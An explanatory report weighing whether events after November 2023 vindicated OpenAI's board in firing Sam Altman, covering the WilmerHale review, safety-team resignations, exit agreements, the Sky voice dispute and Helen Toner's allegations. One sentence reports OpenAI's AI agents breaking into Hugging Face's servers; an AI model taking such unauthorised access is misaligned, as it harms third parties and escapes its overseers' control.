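# Did later events at OpenAI vindicate the board that fired Sam Altman?

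## The firing, the official review and what "vindicated" means

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave no examples. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and by 21 November OpenAI had a deal to bring him back and replace most of the directors. Since then, senior safety researchers have resigned, the contracts OpenAI asked departing employees to sign have caused an outcry, and litigation has put several of the participants under oath. Many commentators treat these events as proof that the board was right, but whether they are depends on what the board is supposed to have been right about.

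### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing. According to *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The directors therefore owed their duty to the mission, and they could dismiss the chief executive without consulting Microsoft, the largest investor.

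Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board once had nine members, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued in *OpenAI #12* (2025) that Altman blundered by letting three allies leave without replacing them. Sutskever and the three independents made up a majority of the remaining six. This report calls those four the old board.

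### Five days in November

The old board's announcement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), gave one reason for the firing. A "deliberative review process" had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and this had hindered the directors in doing their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose the chairmanship but keep his job at the company, and he quit in protest the same day. The public learned only later how the directors had reached their decision, and that Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct.

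Outsiders guessed at the board's reasons. The only statement that added information was a company memo to staff over the weekend, quoted in Fortune (2023). In it, the company ruled out "malfeasance" and any problem with its financial, business, safety or security practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. A rival theory still spread that the directors feared Altman was selling the technology faster than anyone could make it safe.

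Murati then moved to rehire Altman, according to *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023), and the board replaced her. PYMNTS reported that her successor, Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, said the process behind the firing had "seriously damaged our trust" and promised to investigate it.

By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In the letter, excerpted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They demanded that all of the directors resign, that Altman and Brockman return, and that the board first appoint two new independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will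 Hurd". They also alleged that the board had told managers that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier, also signed.

The letter showed how badly the board had misjudged its position, but it is much weaker evidence on whether Altman had misled the directors. The signatories were poorly placed to judge that, since one of their complaints, PYMNTS noted, was that the board had shown them nothing to support its allegations.

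The deal of 21 November restored Altman as chief executive without a board seat. On 29 November, Altman and the new chairman, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, announced the board changes to staff. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, D'Angelo stayed, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

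### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review, and on 8 December 2023 they retained the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long and no report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

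- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing.
- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately recounted its decision and its reasons.
- The directors believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
- The directors did not act out of worry about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.
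- The board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer.
- The board acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman, on its committee's recommendation, and gave him back his seat. The summary does not attribute that endorsement to the lawyers.

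Press accounts interpreted the findings differently. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the inquiry had cleared Altman of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his firing, which is close to the summary's wording. Amanda Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, read the summary as both absolving the board and finding that it should not have fired him. The second claim goes too far, because WilmerHale found that the board was free to fire Altman but not required to. Gerut's observation that the summary never explains where the loss of trust came from is better supported.

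Both camps can therefore cite the review's summary. Altman's defenders can cite its long list of concerns that did not lead to the firing, its account of the board's haste, and the words "did not mandate removal". When Toner and McCauley criticised Altman in the Economist in May 2024, Taylor and Summers cited the review in reply, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). The old board's defenders can cite the finding that its statement was accurate. They can also point out that the list of excluded concerns does not include statements *to the board*, the only kind it had complained about. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had lost trust in Altman because they thought he was not candid with them, but the summary contains no finding on whether they were right to think so.

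There is some reason to discount the review's framing. Taylor was one of the two people the staff letter had suggested as directors, and Altman's message on his return thanked Taylor and Summers for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. The two men replied in the Economist that the old board itself had asked them to serve, and that Toner and McCauley had given the review ample input. Toner has objected that OpenAI never released the full results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. The review's findings that the old board described its reasons accurately and stayed within its powers probably deserve the most weight, because they were awkward for the people publishing them.

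### When the argument took hold

Only a few writers defended the board early on. Ten days after the firing, Ann Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, judged the decision separately from the people who made it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued early on that the directors deserved praise if they were trying to return OpenAI to its founding mission.

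That changed in May 2024. Within about two weeks, Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned, the news site Vox revealed the terms OpenAI imposed on departing staff, the actress Scarlett Johansson accused the company of imitating her voice, and Toner gave her first long interview about the firing. *OpenAI loses its voice*, in the newsletter Platformer, called the board's candour charge "worth revisiting" after the Johansson affair. Maxwell Zeff's headline at Gizmodo, *Sam Altman's 'Inconsistent Candor' Is Showing*, echoed the board's own wording. In *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*, David Meyer (2024) recalled that Altman had seemed the victim of "a bunch of clumsy amateurs" in November 2023, and wrote that if Toner's allegations were true, the firing was no surprise.

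Marcus no longer included the "if" in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, a reply to the technology journalist who had mocked the board as a clod. He wrote that "every bit of evidence" since the firing had seemed to support his side. In 2025, Mowshowitz similarly concluded that Altman's conduct merited dismissal, but with the large reservation that the board botched the firing.

### Three claims

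Skeet and Mowshowitz could both praise the decision and fault the board because "the board was right" can mean at least three things.

- The candour claim: Altman misled the board or withheld what it needed to oversee him.
- The removal claim: what the board knew at the time justified firing him.
- The outcome claim: the board acted competently, and OpenAI or the public would have been better off had the firing stood.

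The candour claim can be true even if the removal claim is false. A chief executive may mislead directors in ways that call for a formal warning, closer supervision or a proper inquiry before dismissal, and the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is consistent with that view. The reverse is also possible, though less likely: directors with strong evidence of deceit could be justified in acting on it even if it later proved misleading. Both claims can also be true while the outcome claim is false, which is roughly Mowshowitz's position, since a board with good grounds can still act so clumsily that the executive returns stronger than before.

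He also argued that, if the reporting he relied on was accurate, either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members were lying about what happened. This leaves out the possibility that the directors were honest and had real grievances, but went too far in choosing the harshest remedy. Someone can accept every fact on the directors' list and still hold that view.

The outcome claim is the hardest to defend because both of its parts must hold. The first is that the board was competent, which was already in doubt by the evening of 20 November. WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not foresee the turmoil added to that doubt. The second part is a guess about how OpenAI would have done under another chief executive, which nobody has been able to observe.

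### What makes an event evidence

An event supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Platformer, while making a case against Altman's OpenAI, conceded that fast-growing start-ups often go through some turmoil. If a resignation would have been just as likely at a company whose chief executive had always been candid with his board, it is not evidence that Altman lacked candour, even if it fits that claim.

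Under the rule, the new odds on a claim equal the old odds multiplied by the chance of the event if the claim is true and divided by its chance if the claim is false. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose someone thinks the candour claim is as likely true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A scandal then breaks that had a 60% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The ratio of those chances is 1.5, so the odds become 3 to 2 and the probability rises from 50% to 60%, which is a real increase but far from proof.

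Four such scandals would raise the probability to about 84% only if they were independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, one scandal would make the others no more or less likely. The events of May 2024 were not independent. Sutskever's departure raised the question of why former employees said so little, and the exit terms were part of the answer. Christiaan Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, conceded that Toner's charges alone could pass for "sour grapes", but gave them more weight because Leike and Johansson had made damaging accusations too. That is reasonable if the accusations have separate origins, but less so if one story prompted the next. Suppose that after the first scandal, a second has a 90% chance of following if the claim is true and an 85% chance if it is false. The second scandal then raises the probability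 only from 60% to about 61%.

Some later events may also have resulted from the failed firing itself. Platformer suggested that people wrongly blamed safety concerns for Altman's removal, which discredited safety work inside OpenAI and helps explain why the company later neglected it. If so, the neglect resulted partly from the board's defeat and is poor evidence of how Altman treated the board before November 2023.

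The same test applies to evidence in Altman's favour. Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact. But Altman had just been fired for an alleged lack of candour and then reinstated, so he would have had good reason to be forthcoming with the new directors whether or not he had misled the old ones.

Hindsight most distorts judgment of the removal claim, because that claim concerns what four people knew on 17 November 2023. A scandal the following May was not among their reasons. It can support the candour claim by making it more believable that Altman was the sort of executive they took him for, but it cannot show that they had enough evidence to act. Hindsight can also bias judgment against the board, because the collapse of the firing within days makes the decision look foolish, even though a justified dismissal can fail too.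 The collapse counts against the removal claim only to the extent that the directors should have foreseen and weighed it. Judging what they knew requires the documents they had and their own accounts of how they used them.

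## May 2024: the resignations, the exit agreements and the Scarlett Johansson voice dispute

The controversies of May 2024 are relevant to the board's claim that Altman was not consistently candid to the extent that they show how he treated other people who relied on his word. The exit agreements show this to some extent, the resignations less, and the voice dispute hardly at all.

### The safety resignations

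Sutskever and Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned within days of OpenAI launching its GPT-4o model on 13 May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) called this message "pretty typical". Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". On 17 May he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about "core priorities" for quite some time and had reached a breaking point, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

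OpenAI had announced the team ten months earlier, in July 2023, with a public promise to devote 20% of its computing power to the work over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work and reported that it never got what OpenAI had promised. Quartz's summary of that report added that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models, and that its budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. A slow start to the four-year promise is not a very convincing explanation for the shortfall, because OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. However, Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI could have spent the computing power on safety work elsewhere in the company.

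None of this is direct evidence of deceit. Leike could disagree with OpenAI's leaders for so long only because he knew their priorities, and a candid chief executive who put products first might have driven away the same researchers. The computing promise is closer to the board's complaint, because OpenAI made it publicly and, if Kahn's sources are right, broke it. But companies sometimes break promises they meant to keep. The episode would support the board's claim that Altman was not candid only if he had given the directors a false picture of the team's resources.

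Leike's complaint about safety also differs from the old board's complaint, since WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not prompted the firing. Someone could therefore agree with all of Leike's criticism and still doubt that Altman had misled the board.

The resignations bear more on the outcome claim. If Altman's successor would have given the Superalignment team its computing power, safety research at OpenAI would have been better off had the firing stood. That is plausible, but a successor would have faced the same investors and competitors and might have made the same choice.

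Many people took Sutskever's exit as a protest too, given his part in the firing. But he testified in October 2025 that he left because he had "a big new vision" that felt "more suitable for a new company", which became Safe Superintelligence. He had some motive to be gentle with OpenAI, because he still had a financial interest in it, which had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Yet in the same deposition he confirmed that he had accused Altman in writing of a pattern of lying. His stated reason may not be the whole story, but it doesn't support counting him among those who left over safety.

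Others who left gave clearer reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her exit on 22 May and warned that technology companies can disempower their critics by sowing division among them. She also wrote that many colleagues were still working on policy and ethics. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, found it hard to imagine that the tone Altman set had nothing to do with the exits, but conceded that his direct involvement was "not clear". By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. AI researchers change jobs for many reasons, so a list of names is weaker evidence than a stated motive.

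The pattern continued at the end of 2024, when, by Rosie Campbell's account, OpenAI told her that it would dissolve its AGI Readiness team. Campbell worked on the team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that OpenAI let team members look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked whether she understood that developing AI took huge amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said that the mission did not necessarily need it.

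Campbell also testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. This supports the outcome claim but is awkward for the old board, because its members lost their seats through a firing they had failed to prepare for.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers published a letter with their own account. OpenAI responded on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but followed a "breach of trust".

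Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR after its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished a real breach or used one as a pretext. In either case, a personnel dispute in 2026 is very weak evidence about what Altman told his directors in 2023.

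### The exit agreements

Piper's Vox article of 17 May 2024 also offered a reason why former employees said so little. She had seen the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. It barred them from ever criticising the company, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity.

Start-up employees often accept lower salaries in return for equity, as Business Insider pointed out, and at OpenAI equity often made up most of what they expected to earn. It vests in stages, and employees generally regard vested equity as theirs, much like salary that the company has already paid. Because OpenAI was private, they could usually turn equity into cash only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. Piper's second report, in Vox on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents to describe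 how the company used this:

1. The incorporation documents of the company that handled staff equity provided that a former employee's vested equity would vanish unless they signed a general release within 60 days. OpenAI could also cut the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and could decide who took part in tender offers.
2. A separation letter told departing employees that they had to sign the release to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then the vice president of people, had signed the letter.
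3. The agreement that employees then received contained the lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. In return they got only the equity they had already earned.
4. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, OpenAI's representatives pushed back, and told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity".
5. One employee refused to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent new papers warning that he could not sell his equity in future tender offers unless he signed.

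A California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Kokotajlo refused to sign and said this had cost him what would probably have become a huge sum. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that earlier exit documents had contained a provision on "potential equity cancellation", said that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Piper reported that the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, bore three signatures, all Altman's. She asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused. Kwon had written in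 a leaked message to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. If so, some people at OpenAI knew of the problem weeks before Vox reported it.

This is the only controversy of that month in which company records can be used to check a specific public statement by Altman. He said OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, and Piper found no case in which it had. But his statement was incomplete reassurance, because OpenAI had threatened at least one person with never being able to sell their equity, which would have left it worth little. Piper could not establish who had authorised the threat. A spokesperson told her that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

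Altman's claim that he did not know is harder to accept, because his signature proves that he approved the document. He may not have read every clause, though, or remembered it a year later, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. "This" might mean either the provision itself or the way OpenAI's staff were using it to pressure people who were leaving. Only a denial that he knew of the provision conflicts with the signature, and even that might have been an honest mistake.

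In April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" in a court declaration accompanying a brief by twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit. According to Futurism's account of the declaration, Altman had told an all-hands meeting, shortly before Vox published the documents, that he knew nothing of the clause. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, noted that Markov now worked for Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but he also told her that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegations about Altman.

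Markov's account is useful evidence of what Altman told staff, because it makes the narrow reading of "this" less likely. It adds less about what Altman knew, since Markov seems to have used the same signed documents everyone else has seen to infer that Altman lied.

Either Altman said something false about what he knew, or he approved a power to cancel his employees' earned pay without noticing. The second would be careless rather than deceitful, but directors who relied on him for information would have had reason to worry about that too. The episode therefore moderately supports the candour claim. It gives little support to the removal claim, because Altman made the disputed statement to staff and the public six months after the firing, and the old board gave no sign in November 2023 that the exit terms had influenced its decision.

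On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also dropped the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from their existing promises, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", so people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them remained bound. Piper pointed out that the company had not yet promised to let everyone sell in tender offers regardless of what they had signed or said.

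Few former employees complained publicly that Altman misled people before late May 2024, but this is poor evidence that he was candid. Until then, the exit agreements meant that many of them risked most of their savings by complaining.

### The "Sky" voice

Sky was one of five voices ChatGPT users could choose. After OpenAI used Sky to demonstrate GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, many listeners compared it to Scarlett Johansson's voice in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her".

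On 20 May Johansson said that Altman had asked to license her voice the previous September and that she had declined. She said he contacted her team again two days before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead before they could talk. NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) quoted her as saying she was in disbelief that he "would pursue a voice that sounded so eerily similar to mine". Her lawyers had sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made the voice. OpenAI said it paused the Sky voice out of respect for her, but she said it agreed to do so "reluctantly" after the letters, according to Fortune (2024).

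OpenAI's defence depends on the order of events. The company set it out in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024):

- On 10 May 2023 a casting agency put out a call for actors, and more than 400 submissions arrived in under a week.
- The casting team cut these to 14 that month, and OpenAI later chose five, including the actor behind Sky.
- The actors recorded in San Francisco in June and July.
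- On 11 September Altman spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later.
- On 25 September OpenAI released the five voices.
- On 10 May 2024 Altman contacted her team again, three days before the GPT-4o launch by this account.

The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* largely supported this. The casting flier was for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging" voices, and it included no request for anyone like Johansson. The actor's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client. In brief recordings of the actor's first voice test, her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Joanne Jang, who led work on the models' behaviour at OpenAI, said that Murati alone decided on the voices, while Altman was travelling for much of the casting. The evidence is not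 wholly independent, because OpenAI supplied documents and the agent spoke anonymously, but the Post also interviewed casting staff and heard the recordings.

Acoustic comparison cannot settle whether OpenAI wanted a sound-alike. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University used AI models to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others. Roughly a dozen actresses were at least as close, and the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar. The analysis implied vocal tracts of identical length, but Sky was slightly higher in pitch and more expressive, and Johansson was breathier. Visar Berisha, who led the work, judged the voices "similar but likely not identical". IT Brew's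 *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024) reported that a synthetic-media expert found no match. A close resemblance is likely if OpenAI set out to imitate Johansson, but it could also arise by chance when a casting team picks one warm voice from hundreds.

The head of the US recording industry's trade body told the Post that Johansson might have a strong legal case. He cited the singer Bette Midler, who successfully sued Ford for hiring an impersonator to replace her in its advertisements. But Ford hired the impersonator after Midler had refused, while OpenAI hired its actor months before it approached Johansson. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought Altman's post and his repeated approaches to Johansson would still need explaining.

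Altman did not handle the affair especially well. He invited the comparison with the film and then denied any connection. OpenAI's first account, on 19 May, left out his initial approach to Johansson, and the company added it on 22 May, after she had made it public. But these were lapses in publicity and in a commercial negotiation. A chief executive owes his directors the information they need to oversee him, but he did not owe an actress who had turned down a job a similar account of how his company cast the other voices. Many executives who are scrupulous with their boards might have posted "her" to promote a product, so the post is very weak evidence that Altman was not candid with his.

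NPR noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether Altman had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as an inspiration. The company said he had not followed the casting closely and had deferred to Murati, who told NPR she had not known what Johansson sounded like until people made the comparison. If Altman did give that instruction, he misled Johansson and the public about Sky. Proof of this would make the old board's description of him more believable, but it would not identify anything he had told the directors or kept from them.

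## Helen Toner's account and the OpenAI Files

The charges that Helen Toner made on 28 May 2024 concern what Altman told his own directors, which is what the candour claim is about. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said that for years he had kept the board from doing its job by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and in some cases "outright lying to the board". She said she could not share every example, but gave four:

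- OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance, and the directors learned about it on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company.
- On multiple occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.
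- In October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

Toner accused Altman of not telling the board about ChatGPT and the fund, and of giving false information about safety. She accused him of lying only in connection with the attempt to remove her. His silence is the easiest to explain innocently, because a chief executive has to choose what to bring to the board. Toner granted that Altman could always offer a harmless explanation for any one incident, but said that after years of such incidents, the four directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them. That is a reasonable way to lose trust in someone, but it can persuade an outsider only if some of the incidents hold up when examined separately.

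### ChatGPT's launch

Altman seems to accept that the board had no notice of ChatGPT's launch. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post that checks her claims one by one, quotes his reply. He said that OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release and that its underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months. He also said he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. The post cites a report in The Atlantic that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know about the launch either. Some who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

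This is a good answer to the suggestion that Altman hid a momentous decision, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought it was one. It is less convincing as a reason for not telling the directors. Releasing a chatbot to the public is a different step from giving software developers access to a model, and a short email would have been enough to inform them.

Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that she and the "entire board" had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT launched "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally, according to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) connected her remark with the preparations for the release. But if the directors learned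 about ChatGPT on Twitter, they can only have complained after the release, perhaps once it had become a sensation.

Zilis is not a neutral witness. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Local News Matters (2026) reported that after Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, she asked him whether to stay "close and friendly" with the other founders to keep information flowing, and he said yes. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him after she joined the board. When a lawyer asked whether her loyalties were divided, she did not really answer the question but professed "an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity" (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*).

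There are also reasons to believe Zilis on this point. She considered Altman a friend, and she left the board before it fired him, so she had no part in that decision to defend. McCauley also testified that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Zilis's ties to Musk are more reason to doubt the word "extreme" than to doubt that the directors were unhappy.

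Even if Toner's account is accurate, it shows that the directors were upset, not that Altman had broken a rule. Nobody has published a rule requiring him to tell them about new products, so the launch is only weak evidence for the claim that he was not candid with them. But if the directors did complain, Altman then knew they wanted to hear about releases, so any later failure to tell them is harder to excuse.

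### The Startup Fund

The $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young companies. According to Futurism's account of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was allegedly not paying out to its intended investors. The board took months more to find out that Altman owned the fund. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that this surprised the directors, and that Altman said he did not benefit from the fund.

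Someone can own a fund in their own name, and so control it, while the profits go to the investors who supplied the money. OpenAI said this was roughly Altman's position. In February 2024 the company said it had put the fund in his name because, given its unusual structure, that was the easiest way to start quickly, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It also said he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* points out that OpenAI would have taken a big risk by lying about this, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company at the time.

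Fortune noted that Altman gave up control of the fund in April 2024, the month before Toner's interview. The transfer fits OpenAI's claim that his ownership was temporary. But it came after the firing and after the press had begun asking about the fund, so a company with something to hide would have had just as much reason to make the transfer.

Toner's claim that Altman "constantly" denied having a financial interest is harder to check. The forum post's author searched for a public denial and found none. The closest was Altman's remark at a Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true. Toner may have meant private denials to the board, but she did not quote any.

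The central complaint still stands, because OpenAI explained why Altman owned the fund but not why the directors had to find out by accident. A director who presents himself as independent should tell his colleagues that he legally owns the company's investment fund, even if he makes nothing from it, so that they can judge whether it matters. Altman knew how to make such disclosures. Zilis testified that when OpenAI considered buying energy from the nuclear fusion company Helion, Altman and Brockman disclosed their financial interests in it and did not vote. She disliked the deal and called it a "major bet on a speculative technology", but she was criticizing Altman's judgment, not his disclosure.

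The Helion case shows that Altman disclosed some conflicts of interest, which counts in his favour, but it also makes it less likely that he didn't realise he should disclose the fund. He may have thought of it as paperwork that would soon be corrected. Still, his failure to disclose the fund is better evidence for the candour claim than the launch of ChatGPT, because it concerned his own position and the directors needed the information to oversee him.

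### Safety processes

Toner gave no details on the podcast of the inaccurate safety information, so outsiders could hardly assess the charge in 2024. She was more specific in a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played at the trial. Local News Matters reported her testimony about the deployment safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release. She said she learned after GPT-4's release that Microsoft had put out a version without this body's approval. In November 2023, OpenAI released the updated GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

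Microsoft's release is weak evidence about Altman's candour unless he knew about it and kept quiet. GPT-4 Turbo is more relevant because Altman made a statement to the board about it. Whether that statement was inaccurate depends on what the rules required. If they exempted updates to a model that had already passed review, he may have been right, and if they were unclear, he may have given an honest opinion. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Mira Murati's testimony that Altman once falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review. Her testimony makes an innocent explanation harder to accept, although it concerns what he told her, not what he told the directors.

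Giving the board false information about safety reviews would be more serious than not telling it about a product launch, because Altman was its main source of information about the company and the directors had few ways to check what he said. They would not ask for a review if they wrongly believed one had taken place. Toner's charge is more credible in the deposition than it was on the podcast because she gave details under oath, but both accounts come from her.

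### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company at the time, and Altman told Toner he was concerned about the paper. He was entitled to object, and even to argue that she should leave the board, but she alleges that he misled her colleagues while doing so.

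The New York Times reported that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal gave a milder version, in which Altman had "left a misleading perception" in one conversation that another director thought Toner should go. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* noted that these sources might have been Toner and McCauley. Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection, without saying which parts he disputed.

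That post called the evidence equivocal in 2024, which was fair. The evidence is stronger now. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that Altman lied to another director about her intentions. McCauley knows best what she intended, but her testimony is weaker evidence of what Altman said, because he said it to someone else. He could also have misread an earlier conversation with her rather than lied.

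If the account is accurate, it hardly matters whether Altman broke a rule. A board doesn't need a written policy to forbid misreporting one director's views to another, particularly to change who sits on the board. This is the most serious of the four allegations, and the only one that might have justified dismissal on its own. But Toner said the directors were already discussing "pretty seriously" whether to fire Altman when this happened, so it added to distrust they already had.

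### What Toner said about Altman's past and the firing

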